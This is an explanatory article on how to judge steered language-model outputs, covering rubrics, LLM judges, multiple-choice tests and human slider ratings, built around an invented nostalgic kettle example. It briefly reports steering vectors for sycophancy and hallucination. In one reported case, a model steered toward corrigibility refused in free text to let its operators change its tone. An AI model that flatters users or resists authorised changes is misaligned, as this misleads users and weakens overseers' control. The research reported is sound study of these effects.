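# Judging whether steered AI outputs have the intended content or style, and comparing steering methods by those judgements

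## What steering is and why its results are hard to judge

Steering a language model means pushing its output towards a chosen content or style, called the target. The target can be a topic such as weddings, an emotion such as joy, or a habit such as agreeing with whatever the user believes. Companies steer models to keep a product's tone consistent, and researchers do it to suppress behaviour they consider dangerous or to test ideas about how a model works inside.

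The simplest steering method is a prompt. For example, *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) steers towards an emotion with an instruction that begins "Respond to the following question as if you are feeling" and then names the emotion. Another method is finetuning, in which the developer continues the model's training on examples of the target. This changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training has set, so that the model writes in the new manner without an instruction in the prompt.

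Activation steering leaves both the prompt and the parameters alone. As a model works out each next word, it turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, its activations, and passes them through a stack of layers. A common recipe, contrastive activation addition, starts from pairs of texts, one showing the target and the other its opposite. The researcher runs them through the model, records the activations at one layer and averages the differences. The result is a steering vector, $v$. While the model generates, the researcher adds the vector to the activations $h$ at that layer:

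$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $\lambda$ is the steering strength, which sets how hard the method pushes toward the target. Several papers call it the factor or coefficient. A negative $\lambda$ pushes away from the target. At $\lambda = 0$ the model produces its unsteered output, which is what the same model writes for the same instruction without steering. This output is also the baseline for prompting and finetuning.

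Vectors of this kind now exist for very specific emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They report that they had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, including "brooding", and took one vector per emotion from its activations on those stories. Steering vectors are attractive because, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), they usually need less data than finetuning, take little compute to apply and can be combined with prompts.

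*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) compared steering vectors with prompting on summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. Vectors gave stronger control in small models, the two methods performed about equally in large ones, and combining them worked better than using either alone. The comparison was possible because automatic scorers already exist for the paper's targets, such as sentiment and readability. For many of the targets people want, someone first has to decide what would count as success.

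### Targets without an answer key

Researchers can measure how well a model does arithmetic by comparing its answers with the correct ones. Some steering targets can be checked in the same way. The 150 concepts in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) include a response with exactly three bullet points and a consistently formal tone, and a short script can check the number of bullet points but not the tone. The paper presents the formal tone as very easy to steer towards and the three bullet points as seemingly impossible, so in this case steering works for the target that is harder to check.

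Nostalgia is harder to check than formality. If a hundred writers each wrote a nostalgic paragraph, the paragraphs would all be different and most would be acceptable, so scoring an output by its similarity to a reference answer would penalize good paragraphs that differ from it. Readers also disagree about what nostalgia means. Some take it to mean a somewhat painful longing for something lost, while others take it to mean a warm fondness for old things and would accept a cheerful description of an enamel kettle.

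Using a classifier, a small model that sorts texts into categories, does not remove the problem. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention* counts an output as a success when an emotion classifier scores the desired emotion above 0.5. This is quick and repeatable, but such classifiers learn from labelled examples, so their scores still depend on somebody's earlier judgement of other texts.

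Disappointing results are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) applied vectors for personality traits to open questions, among them "What are the primary colors?", and found little visible change in the answers. The steering may have failed, or, as the paper suggests, personality may show only faintly in such answers or the context may have overridden the vector. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) found that, as the strength rises, the presence of the concept in the output follows a less clean curve for lying than for joy. This could be because lying is harder to steer towards or because it is harder to recognise in text.

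### Two answers about a kettle

An invented example makes the difficulty concrete. The target is nostalgia and the instruction is "How do I descale a kettle?" The unsteered output is plain: fill the kettle with equal parts water and white vinegar, boil it, leave it for half an hour, rinse it twice. Method A turns this into:

> Fill your nostalgic kettle with equal parts water and white vinegar, bring it to a nostalgic boil and leave it for thirty nostalgic minutes. Then pour it out and rinse it twice, nostalgic, nostalgic, so nostalgic.

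Method B produces:

> My grandmother did hers on Sunday mornings, with vinegar from the bottle she kept behind the flour, and the kitchen smelled sharp until she opened the window over the garden. She let it stand while we did the crossword, then rinsed it until the water tasted of nothing. Someone else has that house now, but I still do it her way.

Ranking these answers means judging whether each one expresses the target, still answers the instruction, and is readable. Most readers would say B expresses the target better, since it evokes the feeling without naming it, but a rater who accepts any mention of the target would choose A. To avoid this, *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which steers text towards particular words, has its language-model rater give no credit for a single mention of the target word alone.

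A follows the instruction better because it gives the proportions, the boiling step and the waiting time. B gives only the steps of letting vinegar stand in the kettle for a while and then rinsing. B is again better on readability, since A's last sentence is incoherent. A rater who has to give one overall mark must weigh usefulness against atmosphere, and two raters who agree on all these points can still rank the answers differently.

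Real steering failures look much like this pair. Braun and colleagues found that as steering strength rises, models first invent facts that suit the target and later collapse into repeating words associated with it. Method A's output shows this repetition. Method B's grandmother is an invented fact, which is harmless in advice about kettles but would be a serious error in a summary of a news article. The grading instructions in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* use the label "over-steering" for gibberish, empty replies, and a reply full of emojis that ignores the question. The label therefore covers both ignored instructions and unreadable text, although a developer might mind one far more than the other. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering methods, a rater gives each output separate marks of 0, 1 or 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, according to *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025).

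### Why a few good samples prove little

For some years the usual evidence for a steering method was a handful of outputs, often printed next to their unsteered versions. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) objected in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* that the field relied mainly on such subjective demonstrations. Samples show that an effect is possible, but they cannot rank methods, because the reader doesn't know how many outputs the researcher passed over. Suppose method A evokes nostalgia on one instruction in ten and method B on eight in ten. After a hundred instructions, A has produced about ten good outputs and B about eighty, so a paper could show five good outputs from either method.

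Even an honestly chosen sample is only one of many outputs the model could have produced, and it may not show how much steering changed the model. Pres and colleagues steered a model towards short-sightedness and gave it a choice between a new car now and a better one in a year, ending the prompt with "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". The steered model continued with "latter", choosing to wait, so steering appeared to have failed. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so a second sample could just as easily have begun with "immediate". Without steering, "immediate" was not among the ten most likely words, which means the vector had raised its probability considerably.

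Comparing steered outputs with unsteered ones also matters because the model may already produce the intended style. Most models would answer a question about childhood kitchens nostalgically without any steering, so judging a method for adding nostalgia by its steered answer alone would credit the method with what the model already does.

Researchers sometimes counted words to measure steering instead of relying on individual examples. For a vector that steered towards weddings, an earlier team counted how often nine terms such as "bride" and "honeymoon" appeared in the output. Pres and colleagues accept this method for topics, but not for abstract behaviours that have no characteristic vocabulary. Counting the word "nostalgic" in the kettle answers gives method A six points and method B none.

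### Why multiple-choice tests do not settle it either

In the other common test, the researcher writes a question with two answers, one of which matches the target, and measures how much steering raises the probability of that answer. No one has to read the model's outputs. Over hundreds of questions, this gives a precise measurement that can be very stable. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models with contrastive activation addition and found that gains on one set of multiple-choice questions predicted gains on new ones with a rank correlation of 0.945.

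A steered model can show the intended behaviour when it picks from set answers but not when it writes its own. Pres and colleagues steered a model towards corrigibility, a willingness to let its operators change it, and told it that they would like to give it a more formal tone. The model authorised the change when it had two options to choose from, but without them it wrote that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

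Two studies from 2026 measured the gap. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, applied published steering vectors to two Llama 2 models and had three LLM judges, language models prompted to act as raters, score the free text from 0 to 10. On 180 of the responses, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.93 with those of human readers. Raj had a single LLM judge score free text from 0 to 4 at negative, zero and positive steering strength, but did not check the scores against those of human readers.

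| Behaviour | Llama 2 models, multiple choice | Llama 2 models, free text (change on a 0–10 scale) | Raj's four models, free text (0–4 scale; negative, zero, positive strength) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (stating invented facts) | rises | +1.60 | 2.08, 1.86, 2.08 |
| Refusal | rises | −0.13, not distinguishable from zero | 2.25, 2.62, 2.51 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | does not rise | +1.11 | 1.35, 2.29, 2.77 |

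Judged by the multiple-choice results alone, the refusal vector works and the sycophancy vector does not. The free-text results from Gao and colleagues reverse both conclusions. Raj's free-text results agree with theirs, since positive steering raised sycophancy but not refusal. The two studies disagree on hallucination. These comparisons need some caution because Gao and colleagues used a smaller steering strength for the multiple-choice questions than for the free text, and Raj had only 24 prompts per behaviour. However, neither limitation easily explains why sycophancy rose in the free text but not in the multiple-choice test.

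Part of the explanation may lie in the letters that label the answers. If the nostalgic option was always A in the examples used to build a vector, the vector may push towards nostalgia or merely towards the letter A. Gao and colleagues tested this with everyday situations labelled taboo, normal or expected. They built each vector under one assignment of labels to letters, kept it fixed, and then reassigned the letters. Under the original assignment, steering moved the score by 4.63 towards the intended answer. Across the five other assignments, the shift towards the old letters stayed between 3.00 and 4.13, while the shift towards the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. On a second dataset, of actions labelled bad, ok or good, the shift mostly followed the meaning. A gain measured under only one assignment therefore doesn't show whether the vector pushes towards the meaning or the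 letter.

Multiple choice also produces no text, so its scores can't show whether a steered model still answers the instruction or writes readably. For example, Raj had to drop 12 of his 288 sets of free-text responses before judging because each contained a response that ran on without ending, even after he raised the length limit.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. It compared several ways of computing a steering vector, first in multiple choice and then in free text that GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10. The plain difference of averages came first on most datasets in both. Unlike the results above, which concern whether one method works for one behaviour, this result is about ranking methods. It suggests that multiple choice can be a reasonable first filter among closely related methods. It does not show that the ranking would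 hold in a comparison with prompting or finetuning, and confirming the agreement still required rating the free text.

In 2024, researchers generally tested each steering method on its own data with its own metric, and few reported whether steering damaged the rest of the text. That year, Pres and colleagues proposed a common procedure and found several steering vectors weaker than earlier reports had claimed. Their procedure measured the probability a steered model assigned to continuations GPT-4 had already written, so it did not judge text the steered model wrote itself. Systematic ratings of steered text have since appeared in AxBench and in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026), which reports more than 7,000 human ratings of emotional tone and text quality.

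## Turning an abstract target into questions that raters can answer

A rater asked only "Is this answer nostalgic?" has to decide alone what nostalgia means. A rubric settles part of this in advance, with written instructions on what to look for and what each score means. Researchers want a rubric to produce agreement, meaning that raters give the same output similar scores, and validity, meaning that the scores measure the quality they are named after. A rubric can produce one without the other. For example, raters who count the word "nostalgic" in the kettle answers will agree on a result that wrongly favours method A.

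### Saying what counts as nostalgia

The rubric's author starts with a definition that a stranger could apply. Nostalgia means different things to different readers, so the author has to choose one meaning. For the kettle example, a text could count as nostalgic if it treats something from the past with affection and conveys that it is gone or out of reach. This definition allows a sad or cheerful tone but excludes fondness for an enamel kettle that still stands on the stove. Another author could reasonably include that kettle, so the definition should appear next to the results to show readers which kind of nostalgia the researchers measured.

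Raters also need to know which near misses don't count, such as a text that only uses the word "nostalgic" or dryly remarks that people once boiled water on stoves. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) produces near misses systematically for a separate test of whether a method can detect a concept in a text. A language model lists words related to the concept, picks those with a second meaning, and writes texts that use the second meaning. For nostalgia, one such word could be "record", which can refer to old music but also to a log of descaling dates.

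The low end of the scale needs a contrast, which can be the target's opposite or a neutral text. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use opposites for SteerEval, their benchmark for steering methods. For each question they generate one answer that shows the target and one that shows its opposite, changing as few words as possible. In their example for pride, "I drove the vision and execution" becomes "they drove the vision and execution". Wu and colleagues instead use a neutral text, which the model writes without any mention of the concept.

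Zero on a rating scale can stand for the target's opposite when that opposite is clear, as casual writing is for formality. Nostalgia has no single clear opposite, since it could be contempt for the past or excitement about the future. If zero meant contempt for the past, a plain answer about descaling a kettle would score somewhere in the middle, and a steering method could get half marks without changing the output. The kettle rubric therefore gives the plain answer zero.

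The instruction can also suggest the target. To limit this, Xu and colleagues rewrite their questions to elicit a related but different quality. For pride, they replace a question about how someone achieved such success with one about the mentors who helped, which elicits gratitude. Even then, Gemma-2-9B's unsteered outputs averaged 1.40 out of 4 on the broadest sentiment targets, so the comparison with unsteered outputs is still necessary.

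### Splitting one judgement into three

The next step is to ask separately about qualities that a single overall mark would combine. For AxBench, Wu and colleagues ask an LLM judge a separate question for each of the three marks.

| Question | What the judge should ignore | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept: is the concept clearly incorporated? | Grammar and logical coherence | Not present at all | Present, but "minimally or awkwardly incorporated" | More fully present and more naturally integrated |
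| Instruction: is the text related to the instruction in topic? | Grammar, coherence and informativeness | Unrelated | Only minimally or indirectly relevant | Clearly and directly related |
| Fluency: does the text read naturally? | Completeness, relevance and informativeness | Highly unnatural, for example incomprehensible or repetitive | Noticeable errors or awkward phrasing | Fluent and almost perfect |

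They had also tried giving the judge both the instruction and the concept and asking for a single rating. This didn't work because the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. A plain answer about vinegar, for example, would have scored well for nostalgia. In the final version, the judge doesn't see the instruction when it scores the concept, so a helpful answer can't make up for missing nostalgia.

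Without the fluency question, a steered model could score well by producing fragments related to both the concept and the instruction, such as "kettle vinegar grandmother Sunday". Wu and colleagues also have the judge write a short explanation before each score, which they say worked significantly better than asking for the score directly. They give no figures for the preliminary experiments behind this finding and the failure of the combined question, so the size of either effect is unknown.

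Some independent evidence supports asking questions separately. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 score student essays on five criteria, either all in one request or with one request per criterion. They measured agreement with human scores by rank correlation, which is 1 when both rank the essays in the same order. On one argumentative essay task, separate requests gave higher agreement on four of the five criteria for each model. Most of the gains were small, and the largest was from 0.448 to 0.497.

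The kettle answers illustrate two weaknesses in the wording of AxBench's questions. The judge should ignore grammar and coherence when scoring the concept, but a score of 1 covers concepts that are "awkwardly incorporated", so Method A's clumsy repetition could lose it marks for both concept and fluency. The instruction question covers only the topic, so Method B's answer, which is plainly about descaling a kettle, would probably get full marks even though it omits how much vinegar to use and how long to wait.

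For the kettle, raters can instead judge whether a reader could do the job using only the text. The three questions would then cover nostalgia, usefulness and readability. None of them tests for invented facts, so a rubric for steered news summaries would need a fourth question on whether the summary is faithful to the article.

### Examples for each score, and a pilot

Words such as "somewhat" and "clearly" mean different things to different raters, so each point on the scale needs an example. Xu and colleagues score from 0 to 4 and illustrate the scale with texts about joy. A sentence forecasting rain gets 0. The same forecast followed by the phrase "Expressing joy and happiness" gets 1, because it copies the name of the target without expressing it. A text about a woman smiling at happy childhood memories gets 2, because it is mainly about remembering, and a text about someone thrilled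 by a promotion gets 3. A text that is all celebrating, laughing and hugging gets 4. The example for 1 is especially useful because it shows the judge how to score a common steering failure. However, the judge sees these same examples about joy for every target, and they don't show what separates a 2 from a 3 for a target such as autonomy.

The author should then try the draft on a small set of outputs, with at least two raters working independently. In the 2026 study *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, for example, two people applied the same written criteria to generated images of two objects used by blind people, a braille notetaker and a guide cane, with 50 images of each. They gave the same final label to 88% of the notetaker images but only 64% of the cane images. One of the disagreements needed only a small change in wording, to "at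 least one section". Others arose because the criteria were too vague, and only one of the two people had taken part in the community workshops that shaped the rubric.

Suppose the question in the draft kettle rubric is "Does the answer follow the instruction?" One rater gives method B's answer full marks because it describes descaling, and the other gives it nothing because it leaves out the amounts. The rubric's author can resolve this disagreement by changing the question to "Could a reader descale a kettle using only this text?" and specifying a score of 1 when an amount or a time is missing. The author should make such changes before anyone knows which method would benefit from them, and should keep the pilot outputs out of the final comparison.

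It is hard to predict which questions will produce disagreement. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two independent sets of labels for 50 items and found a chance-corrected agreement of 0.870 on naturalness but only 0.506 on whether a response had the right length. The paper used different versions of the statistic for the two questions, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Length sounds easier to judge than naturalness, but the labels differed, mainly over the boundary between "too brief" and "just right".

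After these steps, the kettle rubric looks like this:

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nostalgia: does the text treat something from the past with affection and convey that it is gone or out of reach? Using the word "nostalgic" earns nothing by itself. | No. "Boil equal parts water and white vinegar." | Only in a passing phrase. "Boil equal parts water and white vinegar, as my late mother always did." | Throughout the text. "My grandmother did hers on Sunday mornings … Someone else has that house now." |
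| Usefulness: could a reader descale a kettle with this text alone? | No. "I still miss the whistle of our old kettle." | Partly, because a step, an amount or a time is missing. "Let some vinegar stand in it, then rinse." | Yes. "Boil equal parts water and white vinegar, wait half an hour and rinse twice." |
| Readability: does the text read naturally? | It makes no sense. "Kettle nostalgic the boil of vinegar Sunday." | It is understandable but has clear faults. "Rinse it twice, nostalgic, nostalgic, so nostalgic." | It reads naturally. "Leave it for half an hour, then rinse it twice." |

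By this rubric, the unsteered answer scores 0 for nostalgia, 2 for usefulness and 2 for readability. Method A scores 0, 2 and 1, which is worse than no steering. Method B scores 2, 1 and 2, so it gains nostalgia but loses some usefulness. The rubric doesn't determine whether that gain justifies the loss.

### One target at three levels of detail

A target can also be more or less specific before anyone writes a rubric for it. SteerEval has targets for personality, sentiment and features of language, and describes them at three levels of specificity. For the personality target of autonomy, level 1 covers only what to express, so the text just has to express autonomy. Level 2 adds how to express it, through self-directed choice, so the text has to present decisions as the speaker's own. At level 3, the text has to include the term "self-authored".

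Each of these domains has eight targets per level and 30 test questions per target. Xu and colleagues steered three models with prompts and with vectors and had GPT-4.1 mini score the outputs. The table gives Gemma-2-9B's average scores for expressing the personality targets, on a scale from 0 to 4. The difference of averages is the plain steering vector described earlier, and the researchers optimised the trained vector on pairs of good and bad answers.

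| Method | Level 1: what to express | Level 2: how to express it | Level 3: required wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.57 | 3.02 | 2.87 |
| Difference of averages | 3.16 | 3.17 | 0.05 |
| Trained vector | 3.15 | 3.63 | 2.34 |

At the first two levels, answers steered with either vector expressed the target more strongly than prompted answers but related less closely to the instruction. At level 3, the prompt did almost as well as before, while the difference-of-averages vector scored no better than no steering. Its score also fell to near zero on the other two models. This vector would therefore look better than the prompt in a test of only broad traits, and useless for personality in a test of only required wording.

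The near-zero scores were mostly measured with weak steering. For each target, the researchers picked the steering strength that worked best on a few validation questions. That strength was 1 for seven of the eight level 3 targets in the table, compared with 3 to 7 at level 1. Probably no strength produced the required words, so they ended up with one that barely changed the text.

The level also affects how reliably the judge scores. On 432 outputs, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and human scores was 0.81 at level 1, 0.83 at level 2 and 0.96 at level 3. The increase makes sense because it is easier to see whether a word is there than whether a text expresses autonomy. However, the 0–4 scale is a poor way to check for a required word, which a word search would do exactly. A passing mention earns only 2, so an output that uses "self-authored" once, as asked, might get half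 marks.

### Do rubrics and checklists help?

Results from experiments in 2025 and 2026 are mixed, and most come from essays, summaries and general instructions rather than steered text. Huynh and colleagues conclude that examples and background information in the rubric tend to bring an LLM judge closer to human raters, and that complex criteria tend to move it further away. Their results also depend on the judge. When they added three example essays and some context to the separate questions for the argumentative essay task, GPT-4o's agreement with human scores rose on all five criteria, including from 0.452 to 0.554 for word choice. Llama's agreement improved on none of the criteria, and for word choice it fell from 0.547 to 0.507.

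These human raters also scored the essays on the five criteria, so higher agreement shows that the judge and the humans applied the criteria more similarly. It doesn't show whether the criteria capture what makes an essay good. A better test of validity compares rubric scores with the judgements of people who never used the rubric.

In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write checklists of yes-or-no questions in six ways, gave them to eight judges, and compared the verdicts with existing human ones. They tested using a checklist only where a judge's repeated verdicts without one disagreed. This significantly improved agreement with the human verdicts in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist-writing method when judges chose the better of two responses, but in none when they scored single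 responses from 1 to 5.

A checklist can even reduce validity. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) gave a judge checklists of increasing length and compared its verdicts with human labels on two datasets. One contained summaries that matched or contradicted their source, and the other contained answers that were faithful to the given passages or partly invented.

| Checklist | Good summaries passed | Bad summaries caught | Good answers passed | Bad answers caught |
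|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 items | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 items | 79.5% | 80.8% | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 items | 76.7% | 83.6% | 41.2% | 95.0% |

With a ten-item checklist, the judge caught a few more of the bad answers but rejected more than half of the good ones. This happened because good answers often combined information from several passages, which the human annotators accepted but the checklist forbade. A nostalgia checklist could fail in the same way. If it required a named person, a sensory detail and a sense of loss, it would reject a good nostalgic paragraph about an empty bus station.

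A single accuracy figure can hide this. If $b$ is the share of bad outputs, $c$ the proportion of bad outputs caught and $p$ the proportion of good outputs passed, then

$$\text{accuracy} = b\,c + (1-b)\,p$$

For the answers in the table, when half are bad, the judge without a checklist is about 84% accurate and the judge with a ten-item checklist about 68%. When 90% are bad, the judge with the checklist is more accurate, at about 90% compared with 87%. A weak steering method may produce very few good outputs, and a rubric that fails nearly every output will then look accurate. Researchers should therefore report accuracy on good and bad answers separately.

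Who writes the rubric also matters. In *RubricBench* (2026), people chose the better of two responses with 92.0% accuracy when they used rubrics written by humans and 61.0% when they used rubrics written by a model. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the model's rubrics gave them little help. This is a risk for steering benchmarks with hundreds of targets, where it is easier to have a model write each rubric. Rubrics also vary between human authors. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators independently wrote rubrics for the same questions. The rubrics had 10.7 items on average, and those of any two annotators differed by an average of 3.6 items.

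### When the rubric replaces the target

The main objection to concrete rubrics is that they replace the target with whatever is easy to check. Level 3 of SteerEval is an extreme case. "My manager asked for a self-authored report, so I wrote what she told me to" contains the required term, "self-authored", but describes the opposite of autonomy. Raters would easily agree that the term is there, and their score would be valid if the target were the term itself, but it would be a poor measure of autonomy.

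A benchmark's choice of targets can cause the same problem on a larger scale. Wu and colleagues took the 500 concepts in AxBench from labels that language models had written for directions inside Gemma models. They acknowledge that such labels are often skewed towards single words or word fragments and miss higher abstractions, and they suggest this partly explains the poor results of sparse autoencoders, the method that had found those directions. Xu and colleagues suggest that the skew also helps explain why prompts so often beat vectors on AxBench, since in their own tests vectors kept up with prompts on broad targets but fell behind on specific ones. A ranking from AxBench is therefore weak evidence about which method would be best for a broad target such as nostalgia.

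Researchers usually answer the objection by checking the rubric against the judgements of readers who have not seen it. In the kettle example, they would collect outputs from both methods along with unsteered ones, and ask new readers only how nostalgic each text is. They would then examine the outputs where these ratings disagree with the rubric scores. A text that lists a dead grandmother, a sold house and a closed shop in three flat sentences might satisfy the rubric without seeming nostalgic to readers. The researchers would then need to add a condition to the definition or give better examples for the scale.

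This check can catch serious faults. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* used human labels to show how many good answers the ten-item checklist rejected. But when a rubric disagrees with readers' overall scores, the mismatch doesn't show whether the rubric or the readers should change. Furuhashi and colleagues found that checklist items with little relation to human scores often matched criteria that people had written themselves. They take this as a possible sign that human evaluation is inconsistent. Another possible explanation is that people name criteria that hardly affect their overall judgement.

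Agreement between independent raters gives a benchmark for judging a rubric. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, scores from an automatically written rubric came within ten percentage points of a human grader's in 40% of cases, while two human graders came that close to each other in 46.7%. The rubric therefore came close to a human grader's score nearly as often as another human did, although both rates are low. A rubric for nostalgia probably can't do better than predict a new reader's score about as well as another reader could.

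Checking the scores against readers' judgements has two further limits. Readers may overlook the same flaws that the rubric fails to catch, for example by giving high scores to any text that mentions a grandmother and a kitchen. The check also applies only to the kind of text that readers saw. Wu and colleagues use the judge's scores to choose the steering strength for each concept, which favours outputs that score well on the rubric, including any that do so because of its gaps. Readers therefore need to judge outputs produced after this tuning, and a new steering method needs a new check.

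## Rating outputs one at a time

The simplest way to use a rubric is to show a rater one output, ask the rubric's questions and record a number for each answer. The researcher repeats this with many outputs and several raters, then compares the steering methods' average scores. Because each output is scored separately, a researcher can add a new method later without re-rating the old outputs, as long as the new raters use the scale the same way the old ones did.

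### Setting up the ratings

Suppose a researcher wants to compare methods A and B on fifty instructions like the one about the kettle. Each instruction yields one output from A, one from B and one unsteered output. The raters should be blind to the source of each output, because a rater who knows that an output came from the researcher's new method may look harder for nostalgia in it.

The researcher also mixes the outputs from all the methods and shuffles them separately for each rater. Otherwise a rater might read all of A's answers while fresh and all of B's while tired. The previous text can also affect a rating, because a plain answer about vinegar seems plainer right after one about a grandmother's kitchen. Shuffling can't prevent this, but it spreads the effect evenly over the methods.

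Hiding the target is harder here because the question names it. A rater who answers a question about nostalgia 150 times will start to look for nostalgia everywhere. Asking about several qualities each time, such as nostalgia, humour and irritation, helps hide which one the researcher intended. The extra questions also show whether steering added unintended qualities.

The unsteered outputs serve as the control. Including the same unsteered text more than once among the outputs to be rated shows how much the ratings vary when the text doesn't change.

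Finally, the researcher screens the raters, for example with a short test that has known answers and a minimum completion time. The researcher should fix the rules for excluding raters before anyone looks at the ratings, so that raters can't be dropped for giving unfavourable ratings. Strict screening can also make the results apply less widely. For example, if only people who are good at recognising emotions pass, the results may not hold for ordinary chatbot users.

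### Three points, seven points or a slider

AxBench and the kettle rubric both use a scale of 0, 1 and 2. With so few scores, the researcher can define each one and give an example, which leaves less for raters to decide alone. But the scale misses small differences. If method B's answer about the grandmother already earns a 2, a third method with an even more nostalgic answer can only tie with it, and a method that makes every answer very slightly nostalgic may get only zeros. Averaging over many raters recovers some of this detail, because raters draw the line between 0 and 1 in different places, so a small improvement will raise the score from 0 to 1 for some of them.

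A seven-point scale lets a rater distinguish faint nostalgia from moderate nostalgia. But rubrics rarely define all seven points, so each rater has to decide what separates a 4 from a 5.

A slider is close to a continuous scale, so it produces few ties and can pick up the effect of a small increase in steering strength. However, its scores look more precise than the judgements behind them, since a rater who gives an output 62 out of 100 today might give it 70 tomorrow. Usually only the ends have labels, so raters have even less guidance for the middle than on a seven-point scale.

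### Six emotions at eight strengths

In the emotion-steering study from the German Aerospace Center, people rated outputs with sliders. Diallo and colleagues first published the study in *IEEE Access* in November 2025 and describe it as the first human evaluation of activation steering for emotional tone. They used Reddit comments labelled by emotion to make one vector each for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and added the vectors at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

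The model answered 19 prompts, such as "Compare the quality of coffee and tea" and "Write a letter to your parents". For each prompt and emotion, the researchers generated one text at each of eight steering strengths, from 0 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05. They stopped at 0.35 because higher strengths had often produced badly degraded text in preliminary tests.

They recruited 227 native English speakers online and excluded 37 who failed a screening test or finished suspiciously fast. To pass, people had to identify the strongest emotion in at least three of five short descriptions of real experiences. They divided the remaining 190 participants among the prompts, ten to each.

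Each participant read all 48 versions of the answer to one prompt in random order, which took 65 minutes on average. They rated each version on seven sliders, one for each of six emotions and one for comprehensibility, from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.1. They rated the target emotion in the same way as the other emotions.

The table gives the average rating of the target emotion at four of the eight strengths.

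| Target emotion | Strength 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Rise from 0 to 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.91 | 1.63 | 2.95 | 3.10 | 2.19 |
| Disgust | 0.75 | 1.98 | 4.54 | 4.86 | 4.11 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 2.17 | 4.03 | 4.80 | 3.95 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.81 | 4.28 | 3.83 | 1.26 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 2.30 | 3.23 | 3.54 | 2.19 |

Steering worked for these five emotions, and best for disgust and fear. The joy ratings show why steered texts need to be compared with unsteered ones. At the highest strength, readers found more joy in the texts steered toward joy than anger in those steered toward anger, but joy had risen less than anger because the unsteered texts were already fairly cheerful. The joy rating peaked at 4.63, at a strength of 0.30, and then fell.

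The average surprise rating fell from 1.47 to 1.18. The screening test contained no example of surprise, so nobody had checked whether these raters could recognise it in text. That probably isn't the main reason the rating didn't rise, though, since an automatic emotion classifier also detected little or no change in surprise.

At strength 0 the six vectors do nothing, so each participant in the study rated the same unsteered text six times. The average sadness rating for this text ranged from 1.12 to 1.35. Average ratings can therefore differ by about a quarter of a point even when the text is the same, and the drop in surprise, 0.29, is barely larger than that.

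Strong steering made the texts harder to understand. For disgust, average comprehensibility was 5.83 without steering, 5.70 at a strength of 0.15, 4.97 at 0.20 and 2.77 at 0.35. It fell less for anger and fear, to about 4.1, and only slightly for joy and sadness.

Diallo and colleagues conclude that a steering strength of about 0.15 reliably amplifies the target emotion and keeps the text comprehensible. The average ratings support this, but the gains at that strength are modest, between 0.7 and 1.3 points on a 7-point scale. For anger, disgust and fear, these gains are only about a third of the total rise. The high final ratings for disgust and fear come from texts that were noticeably harder to understand.

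### Emotions nobody asked for

Participants rated every text on all six emotions, so the ratings also showed changes in emotions that the researchers had not aimed for. Steering towards anger raised disgust from 0.70 to 2.68 and raised sadness and fear by smaller amounts. Steering towards disgust raised anger from 1.00 to a peak of 3.09. Texts steered towards fear also seemed sadder.

At a strength of 0.25, texts steered towards disgust averaged 2.97 for anger, and texts steered towards anger averaged 2.95. If the raters had scored only the target emotion, the anger vector would have looked successful, and no one would have noticed that the disgust vector produced just as much anger.

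In one published example, the prompt asks for a typical day in the life of a 1980s family, and the unsteered answer includes bacon, board games and spaghetti with meatballs. Steered towards anger at a strength of 0.2, the model describes children who wear the same clothes every day because their parents can't afford new ones, a mother who washes everything by hand and an exhausted father who drinks beer in front of the television. A reader could easily call this sad, and the example for sadness, at a strength of 0.35, also has a poor family whose children wear the same old clothes every day.

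In these examples, the steering also changed the facts, turning a comfortable family into a poor one. The study defines style as how something is said rather than what is said, and compares it to a filter that leaves the facts alone, so this change is a side effect. The sliders could not record it, but a question about whether the content had changed would have.

The automatic classifier mostly missed the increase in emotions other than the target. Its scores for those emotions stayed level or fell as the steering strength rose. The one clear exception was steering towards anger, which raised the disgust score from 0.2 to slightly above 0.5 but the anger score only from about 0.05 to 0.2.

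Part of this difference between people and the classifier comes from how they score emotions. The classifier's probabilities for the emotions must add up to 1, so it can't give a text high scores for both anger and disgust, whereas a person with a separate slider for each emotion can.

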